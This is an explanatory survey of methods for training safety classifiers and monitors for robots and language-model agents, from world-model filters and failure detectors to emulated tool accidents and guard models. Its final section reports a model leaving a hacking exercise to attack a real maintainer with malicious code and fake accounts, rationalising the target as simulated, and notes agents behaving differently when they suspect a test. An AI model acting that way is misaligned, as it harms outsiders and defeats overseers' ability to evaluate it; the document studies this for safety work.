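Networks trained on the same recordings can agree and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. The 1,500 training recordings did not include this zone, so every network in the ensemble kept predicting the old speed, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

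Cao and Bansal measure the model's errors directly. At each step, they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error. When judging the next action, they take the lowest safety value within a radius q of the predicted state:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z within q of ẑ.

The radius, q, is a quantile of past errors. With the settings used for the robots, an error larger than q raises the quantile level by 4 percentage points, and any other error lowers it by 1. In the long run, about one error in five exceeds q, although the researchers also cap q to keep impossible states out of the search. In the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

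They also tested the method on a real robot that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed throws that had missed and counted how many each filter rescued. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best competing one. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, however, Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures than theirs, because it often stopped the robot altogether.

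The method still needs recorded failures. The 3,000 recordings for the simulated robot included 1,286 failures, and the 500 for the tomato included 150. The method is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. The car slid for several steps before it reached the obstacle, so the errors had time to appear. There would be no such warning if a gripper opened above a stone floor.

### Information lost in the latent state

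A filter can also fail because the encoder has discarded information the filter needs. The filter treats two situations with the same latent state identically, even if an action is safe in one and disastrous in the other. To guarantee that it blocks the disastrous action, it must also block the safe one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate how many safe actions such a filter must block.

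They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions, and consider filters that give one verdict per cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. They prove that a filter that accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse at least this share of the safe ones:

1. Let cell j contain a_j safe actions and b_j unsafe ones.
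2. To accept no unsafe action, the filter must refuse every cell in which b_j is at least 1.
3. It thereby refuses all the safe actions in those cells. Their number, divided by the total number of safe actions, is the overlap.

A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum. If three cells contain 50, 40 and 10 safe actions and 0, 1 and 9 unsafe ones, the filter has to refuse the second and third cells, which hold half of the safe actions. The single unsafe action in the second cell accounts for 40 of the 50 safe actions refused.

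Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball must avoid the walls and a block that appears only in the camera images. They trained a classifier on each encoder's output and set its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the danger | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
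| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's, trained with safety labels too | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had lost almost all information about the block, because training it to predict its own next latent state did not require it to keep that information. The filter built on this encoder met the overall 2% limit on missed dangers but missed 15% of those caused by the block. A filter with a low average miss rate can therefore still miss many accidents of one kind. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

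The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of latent cells from 100 to 200 lowered it to about 85% for the world model's own encoder, and it would be zero if every action had its own cell. A trained classifier can also classify actions in the same cell differently, which is one reason the first filter rejected only 30% of safe actions. The overlap is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how a particular filter will behave. Mootz and colleagues tested this measure in only one environment.

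### Video models and missing crashes

Newer world models generate video. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes how developers of self-driving cars use them to produce rare and dangerous scenes for training and testing. These scenes are useful only if the models can show an accident.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) used 100 real accident videos to test whether world models generate a crash when one is about to happen. Each model received a frame from shortly before the collision and the path the filming car took. When the frame came from half a second before the collision, two leading models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. Both had learned mostly from ordinary driving, in which nearly every dangerous moment ends without a crash.

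Most often, the filming car in the generated video braked or turned away from the path the researchers had specified. In other cases, the gap to the car ahead never closed, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished. The first kind of failure is particularly bad for a classifier that judges actions, because "carry on" would be labeled safe based on a video in which the car brakes.

The researchers trained another model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the picture that contained other road users. The model generated a crash in 86% of the accident scenes. It also wrongly generated crashes in 8% of harmless clips from the accident collection and in at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving collection.

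They then used the models to choose between driving on and braking in recordings from a real van, in which a dummy pedestrian crossed the road. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose to brake in all 30 decisions, and Vista in 9. Before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily in 3 of 30 decisions. The new model takes 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, so it cannot check actions on a moving car, though it could produce training examples in advance. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes extending latent safety filters to video models as an unsolved problem.

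In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) reuse real failures of a two-armed robot that handles reels of electronic parts. They combine the robot's movements from a recorded failure with the opening scene of a successful run, and have a video model generate what follows. From 27 failures they made 108 clips, 75 of which showed a usable failure. They labelled each clip by what it showed, which matters because the same movements can end differently in a new scene.

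A detector trained on both the real recordings and the generated clips found 33 of 36 failures in a separate set of real recordings, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real recordings alone. It raised no false alarms in 41 successful runs, whereas the other detector raised a false alarm in 5 of those runs. The difference of five failures could be due to chance. The method shows known failures in new settings, so the generated clips may still lack kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

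*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures that a user describes in words, because ordinary generation may miss them. This can reveal dangers that the model can generate but rarely does. Because the method searches for bad outcomes, it can also make a safe plan look dangerous, so someone still has to judge whether each generated failure could really happen.

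## What safe demonstrations reveal about danger

Recordings of people or robots doing a job well contain no failures, but they still support two inferences about danger. If competent people go out of their way to avoid something, it is probably forbidden, though this inference doesn't cover places that nobody had a reason to visit. If a robot is in a situation unlike any in which it has succeeded, something may be about to go wrong, but the difference may also be harmless, such as a new tablecloth.

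### A detour as evidence

A detour is informative only if we know which route the person would otherwise have taken. Constraint inference therefore starts from a model of the environment and a known reward, such as −1 for every step, and looks for the prohibition that best explains why people gave up reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually, but not always, choose well. If C is a set of prohibitions and route ξ breaks none of them, its probability is

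P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C).

R(ξ) is the route's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all routes that C permits. A route that breaks a prohibition has probability zero. Each new prohibition removes routes from Z(C), which makes the remaining routes more probable. The best prohibition to add is therefore the one that rules out the routes with the most total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

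Suppose people cross this small room, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right.

| a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | b2 | Goal | b4 |
| c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |

Each step carries a penalty of 1. To keep the example small, we count only routes of at most four steps that enter no cell twice. There are seven such routes. The direct one through b2 takes two steps, and the others take four. With nothing to avoid, people would take the direct route 55% of the time. Of the ten people we watch, five go around through row a, five go around through row c, and nobody enters b2.

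| Cell we might forbid | Share of expected routes this rules out | Demonstrations this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| b2 | 85% | 0 |
| a2 or c2 | 22% | 5 |
| a1, a3, c1 or c3 | 15% | 5 |
| a4, b4 or c4 | 0% | 0 |

Forbidding b2 raises the probability of each demonstrated route from 7.5% to 50%, which makes the ten demonstrations together about 180 million times as probable. Scobee and Sastry's program adds prohibitions in this way, one at a time, and stops when the next one would hardly bring the predicted routes closer to the observed ones. Here it would stop after b2, because the prediction already matches.

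Another test of the method used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program first learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It then found the obstacle, but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban.

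### What the detours leave open

The demonstrations also don't show whether cells a4, b4 and c4 are safe, because they lie beyond the goal and no four-step route passes through them. There might be a staircase there or just more floor. Forbidding any combination of these cells leaves the probability of the demonstrations exactly the same, so eight boundaries fit the data equally well: b2 alone, or b2 plus any combination of the three. Watching people walk to a goal in c4 might help distinguish between these boundaries, but watching another thousand people walk to the original goal would not.

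Breaking the tie requires an extra assumption. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule permits a cell unless forbidding it makes the demonstrations noticeably more probable, so it forbids only b2. Another option is to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry point out that a program free to forbid any set of states and actions would always do this, so they restrict the program to prevent it.

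A catastrophe classifier that treats areas missing from the demonstrations as safe by default would label a possible staircase safe without any evidence, while one that treats them as dangerous would keep the robot off safe floor. Scobee and Sastry also suggest choosing from a library of plausible hazards, but someone would have to think of including staircases in it.

The inference also depends on knowing the reward. Suppose all ten people had gone through row a because the light is better there. If the program assumed that people cared only about the number of steps, it would calculate that this happens about once in 1,000 times when only b2 is forbidden. It would therefore forbid a cell in row c as well, and c1, c2 and c3 would explain the data equally well. The program can also miss a real prohibition, because it learns one only if every demonstration respects it. If one person crosses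 b2 unharmed, the program will treat b2 as permitted. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments where chance affects the outcome, and estimates how much risk the demonstrators were willing to take.

### Where a safety boundary gets its unsafe examples

A robot that moves continuously has no cells to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formula and extends the approach to continuous states. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function*, h(x), instead. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and from every safe state some action must satisfy

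rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Take a robot x metres from a wall, with h = x and α = 1 per second. At 2 metres it may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres at up to 10 centimetres per second, so it never reaches the wall. A safety filter built on h changes each proposed action as little as it can while meeting the condition.

Training a network to represent h requires examples from both sides of the boundary, but safe demonstrations supply only the safe side. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) surround the demonstrated states with a thin layer, sample points from it and label them all unsafe, though nobody has visited or judged those points. They prove that the filter can keep the system inside the demonstrated region if the model of how the system moves is accurate and the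 samples are dense enough.

That guarantees staying within the demonstrated region. This ensures safety only because Robey and colleagues require the region to lie within a set of states already known to be safe. In their example with two aircraft, the unsafe samples came from a known minimum distance between them, so the program did not have to infer the danger. Dense coverage also requires many samples. A region ten samples wide takes 100 samples in two dimensions, but a million in the six dimensions that describe the aircraft.

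The layer can also label safe states as dangerous. If the demonstrations form a ring, part of the layer lies inside the hole in the middle. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this puts "artificial" unsafe samples in a region that may be clearly safe. They drop those samples when the robot could not leave the hole without crossing the ring.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of the method, called ROCBF, to camera images in a driving simulator. Yang and Sibai explain in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) that ROCBF labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, even though an expert passed through them safely.

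Yang and Sibai infer unsafe examples from the detours that experts take. They start with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety, simulate where it goes, and train a network to tell those states from the ones experts visit. The network then labels a new set of simulated states, and they train the barrier function on these labels. To measure how much inferring the labels hurts performance, they train another filter on simulated states with the true labels. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or other failure.

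| Task (all simulated) | ROCBF | Labels inferred from detours | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing a round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car passing a square obstacle | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

Detours were a much better source of unsafe examples than edges. On the first task, ROCBF avoided collisions mostly by making little progress, and only 9.8% of its runs reached the goal. For the quadrotor, however, the inferred labels led to eleven times as many crashes as the true labels, partly because of a shortcut that speeds up training. Without the shortcut, the crash rate with inferred labels was 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels.

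On the first task, the network also marked open space far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the experts had stayed near the middle. The grid's fourth column had the same ambiguity, but there the tie was broken the other way.

Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of learning from detours would find both the failures and every state from which failure is unavoidable, because competent people avoid both. In Pong, for example, it would identify the moment when the point is already lost. But the demonstrations would have to cover nearly all of the safe states.

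### Monitors that know only success

In the second inference, a monitor learns what successful runs look like and warns when a run departs from them. This requires neither a known reward nor a model of how the robot moves. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that such a monitor was about 74% accurate on real robots.

Much of this work concerns *generative policies*, which sample a short sequence of future actions, carry out the first few and then sample again. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel from two detectors:

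1. STAC compares successive sequences where they overlap in time. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again is in trouble. STAC adds up these differences during a run and gives a warning when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.
2. A vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. Answers took 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something.

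In a simulated task, two robots had to close a box, sometimes one of an unfamiliar size. STAC caught 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 6% of the successes. Three simpler monitors measured how much the camera images resembled those from earlier successes. They flagged every success with an unfamiliar box, because the box was new even though the policy could handle it.

STAC often misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as steadily putting an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44% of these. With the vision-language model added, Sentinel caught 93% but wrongly flagged another 7% of successes. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. With only 10 failures tested, the long-run miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures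 as they happen and does not aim to predict them. Detection at that point is often too late for a safety filter.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method designed to give earlier warnings of failure. It is meant to raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain at about the same time.

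Two networks can be used to measure unfamiliarity. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the unfamiliarity score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy and computes their entropy, or how widely they scatter over the possible actions. Variance would be misleading. If half the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large even though the policy has learned two good routes. The entropy is low because the sequences form two tight groups.

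FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and compares the total with a threshold set from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

| Task | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 98% | 56% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 100% | 30% |
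| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 7% |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. STAC alone caught 52% on the same tasks and wrongly flagged 17%. With FIPER's thresholds, an alarm on either signal would have caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues still suggest using an alarm on either signal where a failure could hurt someone, but with a stricter type of threshold. In their tests, this combination caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes.

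Both monitors come with a mathematical guarantee, but it limits only false alarms under familiar conditions, as does the guarantee for Seo and colleagues' filter. FIPER's best results used a more sensitive threshold that the guarantee does not cover. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee of catching failures would require recorded failures to set the threshold.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous

Bayes' rule shows what a monitor trained on successes is missing. For any observation x,

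odds of failure given x = (P(x | failure) / P(x | success)) × overall odds of failure.

Successful runs show only how often an observation x occurs when the robot succeeds, P(x | success). Suppose a new tablecloth appears in one in 1,000 runs, whether they succeed or fail, while a gripper that has closed on nothing appears in one in 1,000 successful runs and one in five failed runs. Seeing the tablecloth leaves the odds of failure unchanged, but seeing the empty gripper multiplies them by 200. A monitor that scores only rarity among successes gives both the same score, which amounts to assuming that P(x | failure) is the same for every observation.

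FIPER's second signal, the policy's uncertainty about its actions, partly substitutes for the missing term. A policy that can handle an unfamiliar tablecloth will still choose its actions confidently, so FIPER will not raise an alarm. This works as long as the policy becomes uncertain when it is about to fail. If the policy is confidently wrong, FIPER misses the failure even when unfamiliarity alone would have raised an alarm, because it requires both signals.

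A fatal state that looks familiar is even harder to detect. In two of the ten failed attempts to fold the rope, the researchers had turned it about its own axis, which changes how it bends but hardly how it looks. The first camera images showed no sign of trouble. FIPER still caught both failures, presumably because the rope sprang back after the robot laid down one end, and the run had many steps left. A robot holding a porcelain cup with a gripper that is about to fail might get no such later warning before the cup falls.

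### What recorded failures add

If failures supply the missing half of the ratio, a detector trained on some failures should do better than one trained on none. *SAFE* (2025) tests this on vision-language-action models, which are general-purpose robot policies that follow written instructions. Its detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that takes the policy's internal activations as input. It is trained on successful and failed runs of some tasks, then tested on detecting failures in others. For each test, the table compares one version of SAFE with the best method that used no failure data. Scores are AUC in percent, so random guessing gives 50.

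| Policy and simulated test | Best method without failure data | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 65.4 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 73.7 | 84.8 |

SAFE was well ahead in two tests and somewhat behind in the other two. These comparisons use the best method without failure data for each test, which favors those methods because nobody would know in advance which one to use. A fairer comparison is with a faster version of STAC, which averaged 73.7 on the three tests where it applies, compared with 79.5 for SAFE.

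Some of SAFE's lead may come from its use of the policy's internal activations, because the rival methods use only the policy's outputs. When the researchers also gave failed runs to two novelty detectors that normally learn from successes alone, the detectors averaged 66.0 and 71.0 over the four tests, still below SAFE's 78.0. Recorded failures seem to help, but less than one might expect, as in Seo and colleagues' block-pulling test.

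*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) shows how little failure data a real robot may provide. Its monitor learned from at most 11 failed attempts at a task with a stove and 14 at a task with cups. It reached an AUC of 0.84, with an uncertainty interval from 0.64 to 1.00. To test whether the small number of attempts was the problem, the researchers also cut their simulated data to the same number. They attribute the difference between the simulated and real results to how much of each failure the recordings contain. The operator stops a failing attempt early, so only 9% to 14% of its frames, about two seconds, come after the failure began. Careful operators should stop failures early, and they will stop more dangerous ones sooner, which leaves less data to learn from.

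## Emulated accidents for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to send e-mail, run code or move money. It may do damage before anyone can react, whereas an operator can stop a robot that is fumbling an object. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the programming agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Many such harmful actions are irreversible, so a classifier needs to recognise them before the agent takes them.

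In *emulation*, one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools. When the agent issues a command, the emulator writes a response that the real tool might have returned, and the agent continues from there. A drone's simulator can rely on equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for an e-mail account or a payment system, but language models have learned a lot about both from text. Because no real tool runs, the agent can repeatedly delete a simulated database without doing harm, and each record of its actions can become a training example.

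### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach to agent safety in 2023 with ToolEmu. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes its 144 test cases, which cover nine types of risk and 36 toolkits, groups of related tools for things like bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and an agent that doesn't check which person the user means may let in the wrong one.

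An emulator that returned only typical responses would rarely produce an accident, so ToolEmu also has an adversarial version. It receives a description of the risk in each case and sets up situations where a careless agent is likely to fail. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses a similar pair of emulators. If the agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the adversarial emulator must fill it with sensitive content, such as confidential data. If the agent then sends the file to a stranger, it has leaked the data, but both the file and the stranger are emulated.

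Another language model reads each finished record and scores it for safety and helpfulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent in the original tests failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified as real risks.

About three in ten of the flagged failures were therefore not valid. Developers can tolerate that when they want a list of possible problems to investigate, but it is a lot of wrong labels for a classifier. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving experiment, training failed once about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The 68.8% also covers only failures that the evaluator flagged, so it doesn't measure how many the evaluator missed.

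Newer agents still fail in these cases. Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models through them and scored their safety from 0 to 3. GPT-5 averaged 1.78 and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 1.01. When the researchers told the agents to quit if they could not rule out harm, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its score rose to 2.22, with almost no change in helpfulness.

### Emulators that forget

Emulation has since grown quickly. *CM2* (2026) mentions a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that can emulate more than 20,000 tools. However, an emulator is useful only if its responses are consistent, and a language model may return the contents of a file that the agent has already deleted. A classifier trained on that record could learn that deleting files does no lasting harm.

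In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a conventional program to keep track of every file and window in their emulator, so files persist until the agent deletes them and don't reappear afterwards. They used the resulting records to train a model that corrects an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. The training environment was entirely text, but the model also worked with screenshots of real computer systems, where it cut one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes from 66.5% to 13.0%.

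Emulators also need information about how particular tools behave. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares emulated tools with 50 real records from the workplace app Lark, half of them successes and half failures. An emulator that relied only on the documentation returned generic error messages. One built from observations of the real tools produced responses about three times as similar to the real ones, on two measures of text similarity.

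### Training a guard model

A *guard model* is a catastrophe classifier for language-model agents, and is usually a language model itself. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained one on synthetic records to check each action before it runs. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice and finds an e-mail with new bank details, which a fraudster has sent. (This example is invented.) The pipeline would work as follows:

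1. **Write the scenario.** The program picks a source of risk, a way of failing, a type of harm and some tools. A planner turns these into a task and marks one action as the first unsafe one, here the payment to the new account. It discards any plan that does not have exactly one such action.
2. **Inject the risk.** An emulator plays the tools while the agent follows the plan. It inserts the fraudulent e-mail just before the agent has to decide on the payment.
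3. **Write safe alternatives.** The program keeps everything before the payment and generates two other endings. In one, the agent refuses to pay. In the other, it notices the risk and finds a safe way to finish, such as using the bank details already on file. A separate record shows the same tools in an ordinary task, so that the guard does not learn to distrust every payment.
4. **Label and filter.** Every action gets a label and an explanation. Fixed rules check the format and where each value came from, and a language model checks whether the story is realistic and the marked action is the right one.
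5. **Train on examples.** A language model with four billion parameters learns from 3,000 of these examples to give a verdict, name the type of risk and identify the unsafe step.
6. **Correct the balance.** The guard then practises by reinforcement learning. It earns half a point for the right verdict and another half if it also names the right risk. Whichever class it judges less accurately, safe or unsafe, gets more weight.

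The last step corrects a guard that blocks too much, but it also makes the guard miss more unsafe cases. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 78.4% on safe cases and fell from 91.1% to 86.4% on unsafe ones, so the share of unsafe cases missed rose from 8.9% to 13.6%. This trade-off may suit an agent that mostly edits documents, but it is wrong for one that can empty a bank account.

To test whether the guard could handle unfamiliar risks, Zheng and colleagues trained a version on only two of eight risk sources, malicious requests from users and malicious instructions hidden in data. It correctly judged 74.9% of cases involving the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the model before training. This is encouraging, but the cases came from *ATBench* (2026), a collection of simulated records whose risk types the training pipeline follows, so the test covered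 unfamiliar risks but not an unfamiliar style of writing.

### How the guards compare

Three other guards learned from synthetic records. Safiron judges an agent's complete plan before any of it runs. Its training data come from a generator, AuraGen. *DRAFT* (2026) explains that AuraGen writes harmless records, adds labelled risks of adjustable difficulty and filters the results. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guard trained on records written to cover each type of risk systematically. TS-Guard, like StepGuard, checks individual actions.

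Zheng and colleagues tested them on collections that StepGuard had not trained on. R-Judge contains whole records, while the two TS-Bench collections contain single steps. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, and includes the model StepGuard started from and Llama Guard 3, a filter for chat messages.

| Model | R-Judge | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 89.2 | 95.7 | 73.8 |
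| TS-Guard | 78.6 | 91.7 | 76.2 |
| AgentDoG | 88.7 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| Safiron | 53.5 | 76.8 | 53.8 |
| StepGuard's starting model | 70.0 | 86.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.4 | 73.0 | 82.2 |

StepGuard is the best guard on two of the three tests and performs about as well as the much larger GPT-5.4. On TS-Bench-Harm, though, its training added less than two percentage points. Safiron and AgentDoG did poorly on single steps, partly because they were built for a different kind of input.

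Total accuracy also doesn't show whether a guard rejects too many safe cases or misses too many unsafe ones. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but accepted only 26.5% of safe ones, so an agent could hardly work under it. TS-Guard accepted 94.4% of safe cases but caught only 74.7% of unsafe ones.

When StepGuard checked a working agent's actions in two test environments, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. In these tests, attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads, so the results provide less evidence about accidents that can happen without an attacker, such as a deleted database.

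Some harm is also hard to assign to a single action. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels whole records because the safety of an action may depend on which files the agent opened earlier. StepGuard's input also includes the earlier steps, which partly addresses this problem. But a guard that checks for forbidden actions has nothing to flag if the agent notices a mistaken payment and fails to report it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) proposes also checking for such unfulfilled obligations.

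### Dangers that every model misses

Language models do much of the writing, labelling and checking in these pipelines, so a danger that none of them has learned about will not appear in the data. Suppose that deleting a storage volume at some company also deletes its backups, but the emulator, lacking this information, keeps them. An agent deletes the volume, requests the backups and receives them. The labelling model labels this as a mistake the agent corrected, and the guard learns to treat the command as safe. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may inherit such gaps from the models and the list of risks used to produce it.

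One answer is to have different models check the records. AgentDoG uses four from different families, which should catch errors peculiar to one of them. This helps less with facts missing from the text all four were trained on. To get those facts right, an emulator has to learn from the real tool, as in *MCP-Persona*, or someone who knows the tool has to review the records.

The tests can have the same gaps as the training data. *AURA-Eval* (2026) points out that R-Judge takes some of its records from ToolEmu, so StepGuard's 89.2% on R-Judge is partly a score on emulated accidents. A danger that emulators do not simulate could be missing from both the training data and the test.

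### Accidents written to be noticed

A written accident may also be easier to spot than a real one, because its writer included the danger on purpose. *JANUS* (2026) keeps only records that match the intended risk, and StepGuard's pipeline discards plans without one clear unsafe action. Both rules make the labels more reliable but remove borderline cases.

The results on TS-Bench-Harm support this suspicion. Llama Guard 3 beat every specialised guard there, although it was built to screen chat messages and did poorly on the other two tests. The harm in that collection is probably apparent from the wording. An audit of *ATBench* changed only 5 of its 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, though it corrected details of the risk in 129 of the 497 unsafe records. The verdicts may have been right because the labelling was good, the cases were clear, or both.

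Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of planted dangerous commands and 17% of real dangerous actions. We would expect this difference if planted dangers are easier to see, but there were too few real actions to rule out chance, and the classifier may have changed between the tests.

Developers can make written accidents less obvious. StepGuard's safe and unsafe records share the same history up to the decisive action, so a suspicious e-mail alone is not enough to tell them apart. *ATBench* includes long records in which an action that looks harmless becomes dangerous several steps later. *HINTBench* (2026) adds cases reconstructed from failures found in audits of office agents, and three people reviewed each of its 1,147 synthetic candidates.

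These measures make the records more realistic, but they do not show how realistic the records are. Li, Fung and colleagues examined 40 safety tests for agents and found none whose results had been checked against real incidents. They also note that agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the risky tasks in a test that used real tools in isolated containers, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu. The two tests used different agents and tasks, so emulation explains at most part of the gap. Agents may also look safer in simple environments because they can do little damage there.

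### Replaying a real attack

An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a real case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

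Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns, with an emulator producing the tool outputs. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer.

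With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish its task. A simple misunderstanding would have disappeared as the evidence mounted. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. For example, the model argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files.

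Mythos 5 remarked that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking a real person, which partly answers the worry about emulated records. If an agent makes the same remark in an emulation and then does something harmful, researchers should therefore keep the record. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence.

The opposite error, in which an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, is harder to rule out. In 100 other emulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still attacked in 32%.

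Test awareness matters less for StepGuard's training data, because the plan prescribes the harmful action and no agent has to choose it. It matters more if developers record what an agent chooses to do, since an agent that suspects a test may produce few of the failures it would produce in real use.

The replay also suggests that a guard, a model whose only job is to judge an action, may recognise a danger that the same model ignores while pursuing a goal. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. With few or no additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer even when asked, so a guard with no more information than the agent could make the same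 mistake.

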